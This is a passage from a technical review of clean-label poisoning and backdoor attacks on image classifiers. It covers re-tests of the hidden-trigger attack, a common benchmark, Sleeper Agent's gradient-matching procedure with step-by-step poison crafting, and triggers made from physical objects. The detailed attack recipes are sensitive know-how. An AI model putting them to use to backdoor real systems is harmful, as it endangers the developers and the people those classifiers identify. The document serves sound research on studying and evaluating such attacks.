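The 2021 re-test of the hidden-trigger attack used a version of AlexNet adapted to CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel images. The attack used 800 poisoned images with a perturbation bound of 16 and an 8-by-8-pixel trigger in the lower right corner. The victim retrained the last layer on all 50,000 training images in ten classes. The attack succeeded in 69 percent of trials, broadly in line with the 82 percent that Saha and colleagues measured on the easier task of telling two CIFAR-10 classes apart.

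The two percentages measure different things. Saha and colleagues patched many images for each poisoned model and measured the share that the model misread. In the re-test, each trial used one randomly chosen image, which Schwarzschild and colleagues call the "target", and one randomly chosen class for it to be mistaken for, which they call the "base class". A trial succeeded if the model put that single patched image in that class. Running 100 trials gives a fair estimate of the average success rate, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points when the rate is near 50 percent. But a rate of 69 percent could mean that every model misread about 69 percent of patched images, or that 69 percent of the models misread nearly all of them, and the difference matters to an attacker who can poison only one victim.

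| Condition | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the original attack | 69% |
| Perturbation bound of 8 instead of 16 | 59% |
| Trigger 5 pixels wide instead of 8 | 33% |
| Trigger 3 pixels wide | 20% |
| Features pre-trained on different data | 25% |
| ResNet-18 instead of AlexNet | 18% |
| Normalisation and augmentation in pre-training | 11% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 2% |

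The tighter perturbation bound had the smallest effect, as in the original experiments. A 10-point drop is only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, so some or all of it could be due to chance.

The trigger's size mattered far more. Shrinking it from an 8-pixel square to a 5-pixel square halved the success rate. The 8-pixel square covers about 6 percent of a CIFAR-10 picture, more than three times the share that the standard trigger covered in the ImageNet experiments. The 5-pixel square covers 2.4 percent, which is closer to a sticker on a real object.

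Data augmentation is the routine practice of training on randomly altered copies of the images, here flipped and cropped ones. Without it, the AlexNet in the reproduction was a poor classifier that fitted its training images perfectly but got nearly 23 percent of test images wrong. Adding augmentation reduced the error to about 16 percent, and the attack almost stopped working. The reproduction already normalised its images (rescaled the pixel values to a common range), so augmentation was the real change. Schwarzschild and colleagues added it during pre-training, so the features themselves had become harder to exploit. They didn't establish why, but a network that has memorised its training images may be more sensitive to small changes in them.

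In two of the tests, the victim used ResNet-18, a more modern network than AlexNet. When the attacker also crafted the poisons on ResNet-18, 18 percent of trials succeeded. When the attacker didn't know the victim's architecture and crafted them on AlexNet, 2 percent did. The attack therefore lost most of its effectiveness when the victim switched to the newer network, and nearly all of the rest when the attacker didn't know about the switch.

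The experiment with different pre-training data is harder to interpret. In the original attack, the victim fine-tuned on classes from the same dataset used to pre-train the network. Schwarzschild and colleagues object that this isn't really transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a network trained for one task to another. They therefore pre-trained the network on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The attack's success rate fell to 25 percent, and they concluded that the attack may not work as advertised in realistic transfer learning.

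But the features pre-trained on CIFAR-100 came from ResNet-18 networks trained with augmentation, so this test changed the data, the architecture and the augmentation at once. The attack still did slightly better than when only the architecture changed, and clearly better than when only the augmentation did. The fall from 69 percent is probably due more to the network and its training than to the new data. These figures give no sign that separating the two datasets protects the victim.

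### Percentages and the attacker's real budget

Papers on poisoning usually give the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues fixed that percentage at 1% and varied the size of the training set, keeping the other conditions the same as in each attack's reproduction. The table compares the hidden-trigger attack with two attacks described earlier. Turner and colleagues' backdoor puts the trigger in the training images, and Zhu and colleagues' method surrounds a single image with poisons in feature space.

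| Training images | Poisons | Hidden trigger | Turner and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 26% | 6% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 50% | 10% | 88% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 56% | 4% | 76% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 62% | 68% | 43% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 53% | 92% | 26% |

When the attacker poisons 1 percent of the data, Zhu and colleagues' attack looks very strong at 500 training images and Turner and colleagues' looks very weak. At 50,000 images, with the same percentage poisoned, the order is reversed. The hidden-trigger attack improves at first as the training set grows, then levels off. Comparing papers that use the same 1 percent budget but different training set sizes could easily lead a reader to the wrong conclusion about which attack is stronger.

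The percentage of training data poisoned also doesn't show how much of the target class the attacker must control, as the attack on all 1,000 ImageNet classes showed. With ten classes of equal size, 1 percent of the training set is a tenth of one class. Altering a tenth of one ImageNet class would poison only 0.01 percent of the data, far less than in most experiments.

Schwarzschild and colleagues estimated how much of a class an attacker might realistically supply by searching Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counting how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 pictures (for "frog") and 14 (for "dog"), averaging about 8. The five largest sources together supplied between 20 and 36.

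By that measure, the main ImageNet experiment was already generous to the attacker, since 100 poisons added to 800 clean iPod pictures make up 11 percent of the class. The version with 400 poisons, a third of the class, would require control of several of the biggest sources. The count is a reasonable guide to what someone could do by tampering with one popular site, but it is less useful for judging an attacker who spreads pictures over many websites and accounts. It also covers only the first 100 results from one search engine, while a developer who needs a thousand pictures per class would have to go much further down the list.

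### A common benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested all the attacks under the same conditions. Every attack had to keep its perturbations within a bound of 8, and a backdoor could use any trigger up to 5 by 5 pixels. For each test, they chose 100 random combinations of images and classes in advance and used them for every attack.

In the transfer-learning test on CIFAR-10, the victim froze a feature extractor pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and trained a new last layer on 2,500 images, 250 from each class. The attacker could poison 25 of them, a tenth of one class, which the researchers considered a large budget given the Google count. The attacker crafted the poisons on a ResNet-18. The victim used that same network in the white-box version and either VGG11 or MobileNetV2 in the black-box version. In the other CIFAR-10 test, the victim trained a network from scratch on all 50,000 images,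 500 of them poisoned. The researchers ran similar tests on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

The table gives the results from Schwarzschild and colleagues' project page. It includes two newer attacks on single images: Bullseye Polytope, which refines Zhu and colleagues' method, and Witches' Brew, which uses gradient matching.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, transfer, white-box | CIFAR-10, transfer, black-box | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, transfer, white-box | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
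|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger | 10.0% | 9.5% | 2.67% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Turner and colleagues' backdoor | 5.0% | 6.5% | 1.00% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Feature collision (Poison Frogs) | 22.0% | 7.0% | 1.33% | 49.0% | 4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 33.0% | 7.0% | 0.67% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85.0% | 8.5% | 2.33% | 100.0% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26.00% | not tested | 32% |

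An appendix to the paper gives lower transfer-learning success rates for the hidden trigger on CIFAR-10, 2.0 percent white-box and 4.0 percent black-box. These are probably left over from an earlier draft, which had the same two numbers in its main table. Another appendix table, for the same number of poisons and training images, gives 10.0 percent. On either set of figures, the attack nearly always failed.

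Part of the hidden-trigger attack's 10 percent success rate may be ordinary misclassification rather than a backdoor. Without any poisoning, networks fine-tuned on so few pictures got 20 to 25 percent of test images wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, a given image would land in a given wrong class 2 or 3 percent of the time, and a patch that hides part of the object could raise that figure. The attack also did no better against the network it was designed for than against the two other networks, which weren't used to design it. An attack that works by matching one network's features ought to do much better on that network, as the attacks on single images did.

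Adding more poisons didn't help the hidden-trigger attack. When Schwarzschild and colleagues let the attacker alter 250 pictures, as many as the victim had of any one class, the attack still succeeded in only 10 percent of white-box trials. Plain feature collision, which needs to move only one known image across the decision boundary, succeeded in 93 percent with the same number of poisons.

Frozen features and full knowledge of the network are therefore not enough to make the attack work. Yet in the later ImageNet experiments, its success rate averaged about 42 percent on a frozen ResNet18 and 84 percent on one of the vision transformers. Those experiments used larger pictures and many more poisons, and the victim again fine-tuned on the network's pre-training dataset, so it is impossible to tell which difference accounts for the gap. The benchmark's 10 percent is not an upper limit on the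 risk to a developer who freezes a public network.

In Saha and colleagues' own tests, the original method did as well on random pairs of ImageNet classes as on hand-picked ones, so Souri and colleagues are a little too harsh when they write that it is effective only on hand-picked pairs. The evidence supports their other two conditions much better, that the victim's features stay fixed and that the attacker knows them.

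### Training from scratch

When the victim trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the hidden-trigger attack was tested in 100 trials each on three networks. It succeeded in none on ResNet-18, 4 on MobileNetV2 and 1 on VGG11. The published average of 2.67 percent must be an error, since these results average 1.67 percent. The attack never succeeded on TinyImageNet, but the margins of error in the appendix imply that there were only 25 trials, so the result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11 percent.

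Souri and colleagues later ran a more conclusive test. They poisoned 1 percent of CIFAR-10, allowed the original attack its usual perturbation bound of 16, twice the benchmark's, and tried 1,000 patched source images instead of one per trial. The attack still succeeded on only 3.5 percent of them with ResNet-18, 3.8 percent with MobileNetV2 and 5.0 percent with VGG11.

These failures concern one way of making poisons, and the benchmark already showed that others could survive full training. Witches' Brew succeeded in 45 percent of trials against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and in 26 percent on average over the three architectures. Bullseye Polytope, which relies on matching features, succeeded in only 2.33 percent on CIFAR-10 but 44 percent on TinyImageNet, so feature matching can sometimes work too. Both attacks had an easier task than a backdoor, since they only had to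 change the classification of one known image and needed no trigger that worked on new ones. But Witches' Brew did not need frozen features, and Souri and colleagues built Sleeper Agent on the same principle of gradient matching. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, Sleeper Agent changed the classification of most of the patched images on which the original attack had failed.

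## Sleeper Agent: the attack on networks trained from scratch

The original attack aims its poisons at a place in the feature space of one finished network. A victim who trains from scratch never uses that network, so Souri and colleagues aimed at the training process instead. They altered target-class images so that training on them moves the weights in the direction the attacker wants. They posted the attack, Sleeper Agent, online in 2021 and published a revised version at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2022. (The similarly named "Sleeper Agents" of 2024, which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic discusses in the podcast episode AXRP's *39* (2024), is a different work, about language models.)

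### A training run inside the attacker's problem

The attacker has to choose small changes to a few training images so that the network the victim ends up with misreads patched source images. Write $x_i$ for the training images, $y_i$ for their labels, $\delta_i$ for the change to image $i$, and $\theta$ for all the weights of the network $F$. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly an output fits a label. The problem then has two levels:

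$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde s}\big[\,\ell(F(\tilde s;\theta(\delta)),\, y_t)\,\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\, y_i) .$$

The first line is the attacker's goal, which is for the trained network to assign the target class $y_t$ to patched source images $\tilde s$. The second line is the victim's training, which looks for weights that fit the altered images to their correct labels. Every $\delta_i$ must stay within the perturbation bound, and at most $M$ of them can be nonzero, where $M$ is the poison budget.

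The attacker can influence the first line only through the second. To decide how to change one pixel of one poison, the attacker would need to know how the change affects the final weights, which means differentiating through the whole training run. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the victim trains for 80 epochs in batches of 128 images, which is about 31,000 steps, each dependent on the one before. The attacker also doesn't know the victim's initial weights or the order of the training images.

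*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier shortcut, MetaPoison, which follows the victim's training for only a couple of steps at a time. To produce reliable poisons, MetaPoison has to average over 24 surrogate networks at different stages of training. By the paper's estimate, this takes as much computation as about 8,900 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10, and poisoning ImageNet the same way would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor. The paper's own method, gradient matching, takes less than four hours, and Sleeper Agent builds on it.

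### Matching the attacker's gradient

At each step of training, the victim computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. If the training set contained a patched mountain bike with the label "iPod", its gradient would move the weights as the attacker wants. BadNets uses such images as poison, but a hidden-trigger attack may not. Gradient matching instead slightly alters the pixels of a correctly labelled iPod image so that its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the patched bike's.

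Let $a$ be the attacker's gradient, averaged over patched source images with the target label, and let $g$ be the average gradient of the poisons with their correct labels:

$$a = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde s}\big[\ell(F(\tilde s;\theta), y_t)\big], \qquad g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta), y_i) .$$

The attacker adjusts the perturbations to minimise

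$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{g \cdot a}{\|g\|\,\|a\|} .$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal{A}$ is 0 when they point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

Real gradients have one entry for each of the network's millions of weights, but two entries are enough for an example. Let the attacker's gradient be $a = (3, 4)$. If the poisons' gradient is $(4, 3)$, the dot product is 24 and both vectors have length 5, so $\mathcal{A} = 1 - 24/25 = 0.04$. If the poisons' gradient is $(4, -3)$, the dot product is 0 and $\mathcal{A} = 1$.

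Now suppose the victim takes a step of size $\eta$ against the poisons' gradient. To first order, the attacker's loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ becomes

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \eta\, g \cdot a = L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \eta\,\|g\|\,\|a\|\,(1 - \mathcal{A}) .$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and $g = (4, 3)$, the attacker's loss falls by about 0.24. An attacker who controlled the weights directly could lower it by 0.25 with a step of the same length. With $g = (4, -3)$, the attacker's loss does not fall.

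Geiping and colleagues extend this argument to a whole training run. They prove that if the steps are small enough, and the cosine between the victim's full training gradient and the attacker's gradient eventually stays above a fixed positive number, then training converges to a point where the gradient of the attacker's loss is zero.

The attacker cannot fully meet the theorem's assumptions. The attacker aligns only the poisons' gradient, and only at a surrogate's weights, while the victim averages the gradients of poisons and clean images at weights the attacker has never seen. When 1 percent of the images are poisons, a batch of 128 contains 1.3 of them on average, and more than a quarter of batches contain none.

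Measurements suggest that enough of the alignment survives. Geiping and colleagues tracked the cosine between the attacker's gradient and each batch's gradient while a ResNet-18 trained. Early on, the cosine was positive with or without poisons, because an untrained network hasn't learned anything yet. It then turned negative in the clean network, meaning that ordinary training worked against the attacker, but stayed positive on average in the poisoned one.

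They also replaced the objective and kept the rest of the procedure the same. These tests aimed to change the classification of one chosen image, with no trigger. Against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, gradient matching succeeded 90 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Bullseye Polytope's feature-matching objective and 1 percent for Poison Frogs' objective. Against a shallower, six-layer network, with a looser bound of 32, the three objectives succeeded 86, 79 and 53 percent of the time. Feature matching did badly only on the deeper network with the tighter bound, and one likely reason is that it uses only the output of one layer, while gradient matching takes the weights of every layer into account.

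### From one image to a whole class

Early results suggested that Witches' Brew would not extend well from one target image to many. With 1 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Geiping and colleagues found that success fell from 90 percent for one image to 65 percent for two and 36 percent for four. When they poisoned 4 percent of the data and targeted 16 images at once, they succeeded with 18 percent of them. The images came from the same class but otherwise had little in common, so each one used up part of the poisoning budget.

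The trigger probably makes a backdoor for a whole class feasible. The source images all contain the same patch when the attack is triggered, so their gradients should have a large part in common, which a single set of poisons can match.

Souri and colleagues craft the poisons as follows:

1. Train a surrogate network on clean data.
2. Compute the length of the gradient that each target-class image produces at the surrogate's weights, and choose the $M$ images with the longest gradients.
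3. Paste the trigger at random positions on source-class training images, and average their gradients towards the target label to get $a$.
4. Adjust the perturbations to reduce $\mathcal{A}$, flipping and cropping the poisons at random as the victim will, and keep every pixel within the bound.
5. At regular intervals, retrain the surrogate on the training set with the current poisons in it, then return to step 3.

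In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker retrains the surrogate four times. The patched images from step 3 never leave the attacker's computer.

The random flips and crops in step 4 come from Geiping and colleagues, who tested the single-image attack on victims that used such augmentation. The attack worked 33 percent of the time when the attacker ignored the augmentation and 91 percent when the attacker allowed for it. Augmentation nearly defeated the original hidden-trigger attack in the 2021 re-test, but an attacker who knows about it can avoid most of its effect.

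Souri and colleagues tested the other three refinements separately on ResNet-18, with 500 poisons and a bound of 16:

| Version of the attack | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Trigger always in the bottom right corner | 19.25% |
| Trigger at random positions | 33.95% |
| Random positions and retraining | 59.42% |
| Random positions and poison selection | 63.49% |
| All three | 85.27% |

Selection and retraining each add 20 to 30 points. Each adds almost as much when the other is already in use, which suggests that they solve different problems.

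Selection makes up for the alignment objective's disregard of gradient length. $\mathcal{A}$ depends only on the directions of the gradients, but the fall in the attacker's loss also depends on the length of $g$. Suppose a batch contains one poison and 127 clean images, and each clean image has a gradient of length 0.05 pointing directly against the attacker's direction, for a total of 6.35. A poison with gradient $(4, 3)$ contributes 4.8 in the attacker's direction, so the batch's total in that direction is still negative. A poison with gradient $(8, 6)$ is no better aligned but contributes 9.6, which makes the total positive.

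Long gradients generally come from images that the surrogate classifies wrongly or with little confidence. By selecting these, the attacker gets images that are already hard to recognise, rather than altering them to be so as Turner and colleagues did. In the experiments, the attacker could choose from all 5,000 training images of the target class. Souri and colleagues justify this by imagining an attacker who decides which pictures to post online, but that attacker would be choosing from a private collection, which might contain fewer good candidates.

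Training on the poisons changes the weights of the victim's network, and a surrogate trained only on clean data doesn't reflect that change. The same effect made feature collision fail when all the layers could change. Retraining the surrogate on the poisoned data lets the attacker observe the change in advance and adjust the perturbations to the new weights. Success rose from 63 percent without retraining to 71 percent with two rounds and 85 percent with four, but eight rounds raised it only to 86 percent. Each round adds another 40 epochs of training.

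The benefit of random trigger positions is harder to explain, because a trigger that is always in the same corner should be easier to learn. Averaging over many positions may keep the poisons from depending on quirks in how the surrogate processes one corner of the image.

Souri and colleagues also measured the cosine between the poisons' gradient and the attacker's gradient at each epoch of the victim's training. It was much higher with selection and retraining than without. In a clean network tested for comparison, the success rate on patched images was almost zero, so the patch alone does not explain the attack's results.

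### Results on CIFAR-10

For the main test, Souri and colleagues drew 24 random pairs of classes, poisoned 1 percent of the training set with perturbations bounded by 16, and used an 8-by-8-pixel trigger. The attacker knew the victim's architecture but not its weights.

| | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images, clean model | 92.3% | 88.2% | 89.0% |
| Same, poisoned model | 92.2% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
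| Patched source images still classified correctly | 13.0% | 21.1% | 18.0% |
| Attack success | 85.3% | 72.9% | 75.2% |

A victim could hardly detect the attack from the accuracy figures. On ResNet-18, accuracy on unpatched source-class images fell a little further, from 92.4 to 91.5 percent, but the uncertainty in each figure is about as large as the drop.

Souri and colleagues also included Sleeper Agent in the comparison on networks trained from scratch, where the original attack had failed. Sleeper Agent succeeded on 80.5 percent of patched source images, averaged over the three architectures, against 4.1 percent for the original attack and 3.7 percent for Turner and colleagues' label-consistent backdoor. All three attacks used the same class pairs, poisoning budget and perturbation bound.

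The comparison puts Turner and colleagues' backdoor at a disadvantage, because it places a trigger in the training images and Souri and colleagues had to fade that trigger to fit the bound. In the 2021 re-test, the same attack with 500 poisons and a more visible trigger succeeded in 92 percent of trials. The weakest version of Sleeper Agent in the ablation, without selection, retraining or random positions, still reached 19 percent, so the change of objective explains some of the improvement, but the refinements explain most of it.

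The results varied widely between runs. The standard error of the ResNet-18 result is 5.9 points over 24 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 29 points. Most runs exceeded 95 percent, according to Souri and colleagues, so for the average to be 85, the others must have averaged less than 75, and some must have done much worse. Souri and colleagues attribute the failures largely to the choice of classes, since in some classes the object fills the picture and dominates it even with a trigger pasted on.

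The average success rate varies noticeably with the class pairs sampled. For VGG11, it was 75 percent in the main test and 87 percent in the comparison with earlier attacks. A real attacker cares about one pair of classes, and can estimate the attack's chance of success by training a private copy of the victim's network on the poisons before releasing them.

The design of the trigger matters little. When Souri and colleagues generated a new random patch for every run instead of reusing one from the original attack, the attack success rate was 82 percent. The attacker must still choose the trigger before making the poisons, because the trigger determines $a$.

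### How many poisons, and how visible

Souri and colleagues also varied the number of poisons on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 as the victim.

| Poisons | Share of training set | Share of target class | Attack success | Patched source images still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 24.7% | 61.0% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2% | 49.8% | 40.1% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 5% | 72.5% | 22.8% |
| 500 | 1% | 10% | 85.1% | 13.1% |

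With half the full poisoning budget, the attack succeeds 72 percent of the time. Schwarzschild and colleagues counted image search results and found that the largest single source supplied about 8 percent of the pictures for a class on average, so someone who controlled one popular site could plausibly poison 5 percent of a class. With 50 poisons, the attack becomes unreliable, and the network assigns about 14 percent of patched source images to a class that is neither the right one nor the attacker's.

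The images that carry the perturbations limit how well small attacks work. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) generated new images instead of selecting from existing ones. They used a diffusion model, which produces an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step, and at each step they adjusted the image slightly to lower the alignment loss. They then applied Sleeper Agent to the generated images, kept the poisons with the lowest loss, and put them in the training set in place of ordinary images.

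With 25 poisons, or half a percent of the target class, this raised success on ResNet-18 from 13 to 35 percent, and with 50 poisons, from 29 to 48 percent. The generated pictures also still matched their labels. When people sorted a mix of generated pictures and real photographs into the ten classes, they got 97 percent of the generated ones right and 93 percent of the real ones. But the perturbation bound now applies only to the last stage, so it doesn't limit how the generator shapes the picture. The attacker also needs a diffusion model trained on similar data, and has to make many more poisons than the attack will use.

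The perturbation bound matters far more here than it did for the original attack. With frozen features, cutting the bound from 16 to 8 cost Saha and colleagues 2 points of attack success. For Sleeper Agent with 500 poisons, the same cut reduced success from 85 to 37 percent:

| Perturbation bound | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 37.3% | 55.8% | 63.3% | 78.0% | 84.6% |

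Sleeper Agent has to control the gradients of a network that is still learning, instead of reaching a point in a fixed feature space, and it uses the full perturbation the bound allows. This weakens its claim to be invisible, because an early version of the Sleeper Agent paper cites evidence that people inspecting the data can spot poisons made with a bound of 16. The high success rates come from perturbations that a careful annotator might notice, and less visible ones work about a third of the time.

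The attacker can also use a smaller trigger by accepting more visible poisons. With a 6-by-6-pixel patch (a little over half the area of the standard one) and a looser bound of 20, the attack succeeded 65 percent of the time.

### When the attacker doesn't know the architecture

So far, the attacker has crafted poisons on a network of the same type as the victim's. When Souri and colleagues crafted poisons on a single ResNet-18 and trained other architectures on them, the attack's success rate fell to about 30 percent. They then crafted poisons on several surrogate networks at once, so that the poisons had to match the attacker's gradient in every network.

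| Surrogates | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: MobileNetV2 | Victim: VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, with retraining | not tested | 29.1% | 32.0% |
| Two MobileNetV2 and two ResNet-34 | 70.3% | not tested | 46.5% |
| Four networks of the two other architectures | 63.1% | 42.4% | 55.3% |
| Six networks, including the victim's architecture | 68.5% | 67.3% | 85.4% |

The attack still succeeded 63 percent of the time when the surrogates were only MobileNetV2 and VGG11 networks, so the 70 percent figure does not depend mainly on the similarity between ResNet-34 and ResNet-18. A single ResNet-18 surrogate without retraining had the same 63 percent success rate, so on this victim, four surrogates of other types were as useful as one of the victim's own type. MobileNetV2 was harder to attack without a MobileNetV2 surrogate.

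None of the ensembles in the table used retraining, so an attacker who added it could probably do better. When the architecture is known, though, retraining uses computing time better than ensembling does. Four ResNet-18 surrogates without retraining reached 75 percent, while one surrogate retrained four times, with about the same amount of training, reached 85 percent. Combining both methods took roughly four times as much computation and added only another 3 points.

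In these tests the attacker lacks information about the victim's network but still trains the surrogates on the victim's training images. Geiping and colleagues relaxed that assumption for their single-image attack on ImageNet. They trained the surrogate and the victim on different random parts of the data, so the victim also missed some of the poisons. The attack still succeeded 80 percent of the time when each network was missing half the data, and 60 percent of the time when each was missing 70 percent. These figures are rough because each setting had only five runs, and missing data might weaken a backdoor more than an attack on one image.

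### Poisons from any class

Feature collision draws its poisons from the target class because they must carry the label the attacker wants patched images to receive. Gradient matching doesn't require this. An altered picture of a ship, correctly labelled "ship", can help make the network classify patched dogs as cats if the picture's gradient moves the weights in the right direction.

Souri and colleagues tried choosing poisons from all ten classes, taking the images with the largest gradients. With 500 poisons, the attack succeeded 42 percent of the time, about half the rate for poisons from the target class alone. With 1,500, it succeeded 67 percent of the time. Choosing from every class means the attacker needs more poisons in total, but a smaller share of any one class. If the 1,500 poisons were spread evenly, they would make up 3 percent of each class instead of 30 percent of one. A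 victim who suspects a backdoor towards a particular class therefore can't rule it out by checking only that class's images.

### ImageNet

For ImageNet, the attacker used publicly available pre-trained networks as surrogates, retrained them twice while crafting the poisons, and kept the perturbations within a bound of 16. The trigger was 30 pixels wide, as in the original attack. The victim trained a network from scratch, and the attack succeeded on 44 percent of patched source images with ResNet-18 and 41 percent with MobileNetV2. Retraining the surrogates was essential here too, since without it the success rate with ResNet-18 was 22 percent.

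A random guess among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1 percent of the time, so these are real backdoors, but each average covers only four pairs of classes. The original attack reached a similar rate, 36 percent, with 400 poisons on the same 1,000 classes, but its victim retrained only the last layer.

The attacker altered 0.05 percent of the training set. Souri and colleagues count that as 500 images, though at ImageNet's usual size it would be slightly more than 600. That is between two fifths and half of an average class. Success fell to 27 percent with 250 poisons, about a fifth of the class, and was 28 percent with 500 poisons and a bound of 8.

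Varying the trigger's size had a smaller effect. A 25-pixel patch gave 38 percent and a 45-pixel one 51 percent. When Souri and colleagues loosened the bound on the poisons to 24, the smaller patch did better than the larger one, at 52 percent.

On clean images, the poisoned ResNet-18 was about 2 points less accurate than the unpoisoned one, and the poisoned MobileNetV2 was about 3 points less accurate. These drops are larger than on CIFAR-10, but the poisons may not be responsible for them. Poisons make up only one image in 2,000, and the accuracies for the unpoisoned networks appear to come from downloaded networks, which were trained with a different recipe from the victim's.

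Sleeper Agent succeeded less often on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even with the same number of poisons or a similar share of the class. In the 2024 follow-up, Souri and colleagues let the attacker poison 100 ImageNet images, about 8 percent of a class. The attack succeeded 3.5 percent of the time, or 14 percent when it started from generated pictures. On CIFAR-10, it had succeeded 50 percent of the time with 100 poisons, and about 80 percent with a similar share of the class.

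## Physical objects as triggers that no training photo contains

Saha and colleagues chose a visible patch because an attacker could stick one on a real object. But in their tests, and in those of Sleeper Agent, software pasted the same pixels onto every test image. Someone trying to fool a camera at a door can't edit the picture before the classifier receives it, so they need an object that works just by being in view.

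Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) tried this with glasses in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They blended a digital picture of the glasses into a face recognition system's training photos, then tested it on photos of people wearing the real pair. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran a larger study in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They took 3,205 photos of ten volunteers with and without seven objects, such as sunglasses, a bandana and stickers, and added photos of people wearing the trigger to the training set under the wrong name. When these mislabeled photos made up 25 percent of the training data, six of the seven objects fooled a VGG16 network at least 98 percent of the time.

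With the seventh object, a pair of earrings, the attack succeeded only 69 percent of the time. When Wenger and colleagues used editing software to move the earrings to the middle of the face, the success rate rose to 99 percent. When they moved the sunglasses to the neck, the success rate fell from 99 to 81 percent. Face recognition networks rely mostly on the centre of the face, so an attacker can't use just any object.

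Both attacks put the trigger in the training photos and gave those photos false labels. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid doing either in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*. Dao, Doan and Wong published a reworked version, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, at AAAI in 2026. The results below come from that version unless otherwise stated.

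### Why an object is harder to use than a patch

A pasted patch looks the same in every picture, so a network can memorise it. A tennis ball's apparent size, colour and shape change with distance, light and whatever partly covers it, so the network has to learn what photographs of the ball have in common.

Dao and colleagues used mislabelled poisons to compare digital pictures of an object with photographs of the real one. They first pasted a digital picture of the object onto some training images and tested the trained network on photographs of the real object. When the victim retrained every layer, the attack succeeded 17 percent of the time with sunglasses, 27 percent with a tennis ball and 1 percent with a phone. When the poisons were photographs of the real object, the rates were 99.5, 73 and 56 percent.

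Wenger and colleagues found that pasted sunglasses and bandanas worked about as well as real ones. But they retrained only the model's last two layers and poisoned up to 40 percent of the training data, compared with less than 0.3 percent in the later study. A crude imitation of the object may be enough when the attacker can supply that many poisoned images.

The attacker also needs photographs of the source class with the physical trigger in many settings, whereas a digital patch can be added to any source image with one line of arithmetic. These photographs are easy to take if the attacker is the source. Dao and colleagues imagine an employee who puts on a particular pair of sunglasses so that the company's system identifies him as the chief executive. Getting the photographs would be much harder for an attacker who wanted the system to misidentify strangers.

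### Condensing many photographs into a few poisons

Dataset distillation replaces a large training set with a small artificial one that has nearly the same effect on a model. Dao and colleagues treat poison crafting as a case of it. Suppose the attacker has a few hundred photographs of cats with tennis balls and wants the victim to classify such cats as koalas. The crude method is to add the photographs to the training set with the label "koala". The hidden-trigger method is to alter about 27 real koala pictures so that training on them leads to the same weights:

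$$\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{poisons}}(\theta) \approx \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{mislabelled cats}}(\theta) .$$

Here $L$ is the average training loss on each set. Solving exactly for the pixel changes would require inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every weight in the network, so Dao and colleagues try three approximations.

**Parameter matching** compares weights. The attacker starts two copies of a network from the same weights $\theta_t$, trains one for $m$ steps on the mislabelled cats to reach $\theta^*_{t+m}$, and trains the other for a single step on the poisons to reach $\theta_{t+1}$. The attacker then adjusts the poisons to minimise

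$$\frac{\|\theta^*_{t+m} - \theta_{t+1}\|^2}{\|\theta^*_{t+m} - \theta_t\|^2} .$$

The ratio is 1 if the step on the poisons doesn't change the weights, and 0 if that one step brings them to where the other copy's $m$ steps end.

**Gradient matching** uses the same cosine objective as Sleeper Agent but computes the attacker's gradient from a different loss, $\max(F_s - F_t, -k)$, where $F_s$ and $F_t$ are the network's scores for the source and target classes. If a cat with a ball scores 5 for "cat" and 2 for "koala", the loss is 3. Minimizing it pushes the cat score down and the koala score up until "koala" leads by $k$.

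**Feature matching** compares averages in feature space. With $n$ trigger photographs $\tilde{s}_i$ and $M$ poisons $z_j$, the attacker minimises

$$\left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\tilde{s}_i) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f(z_j) \right\|^2 .$$

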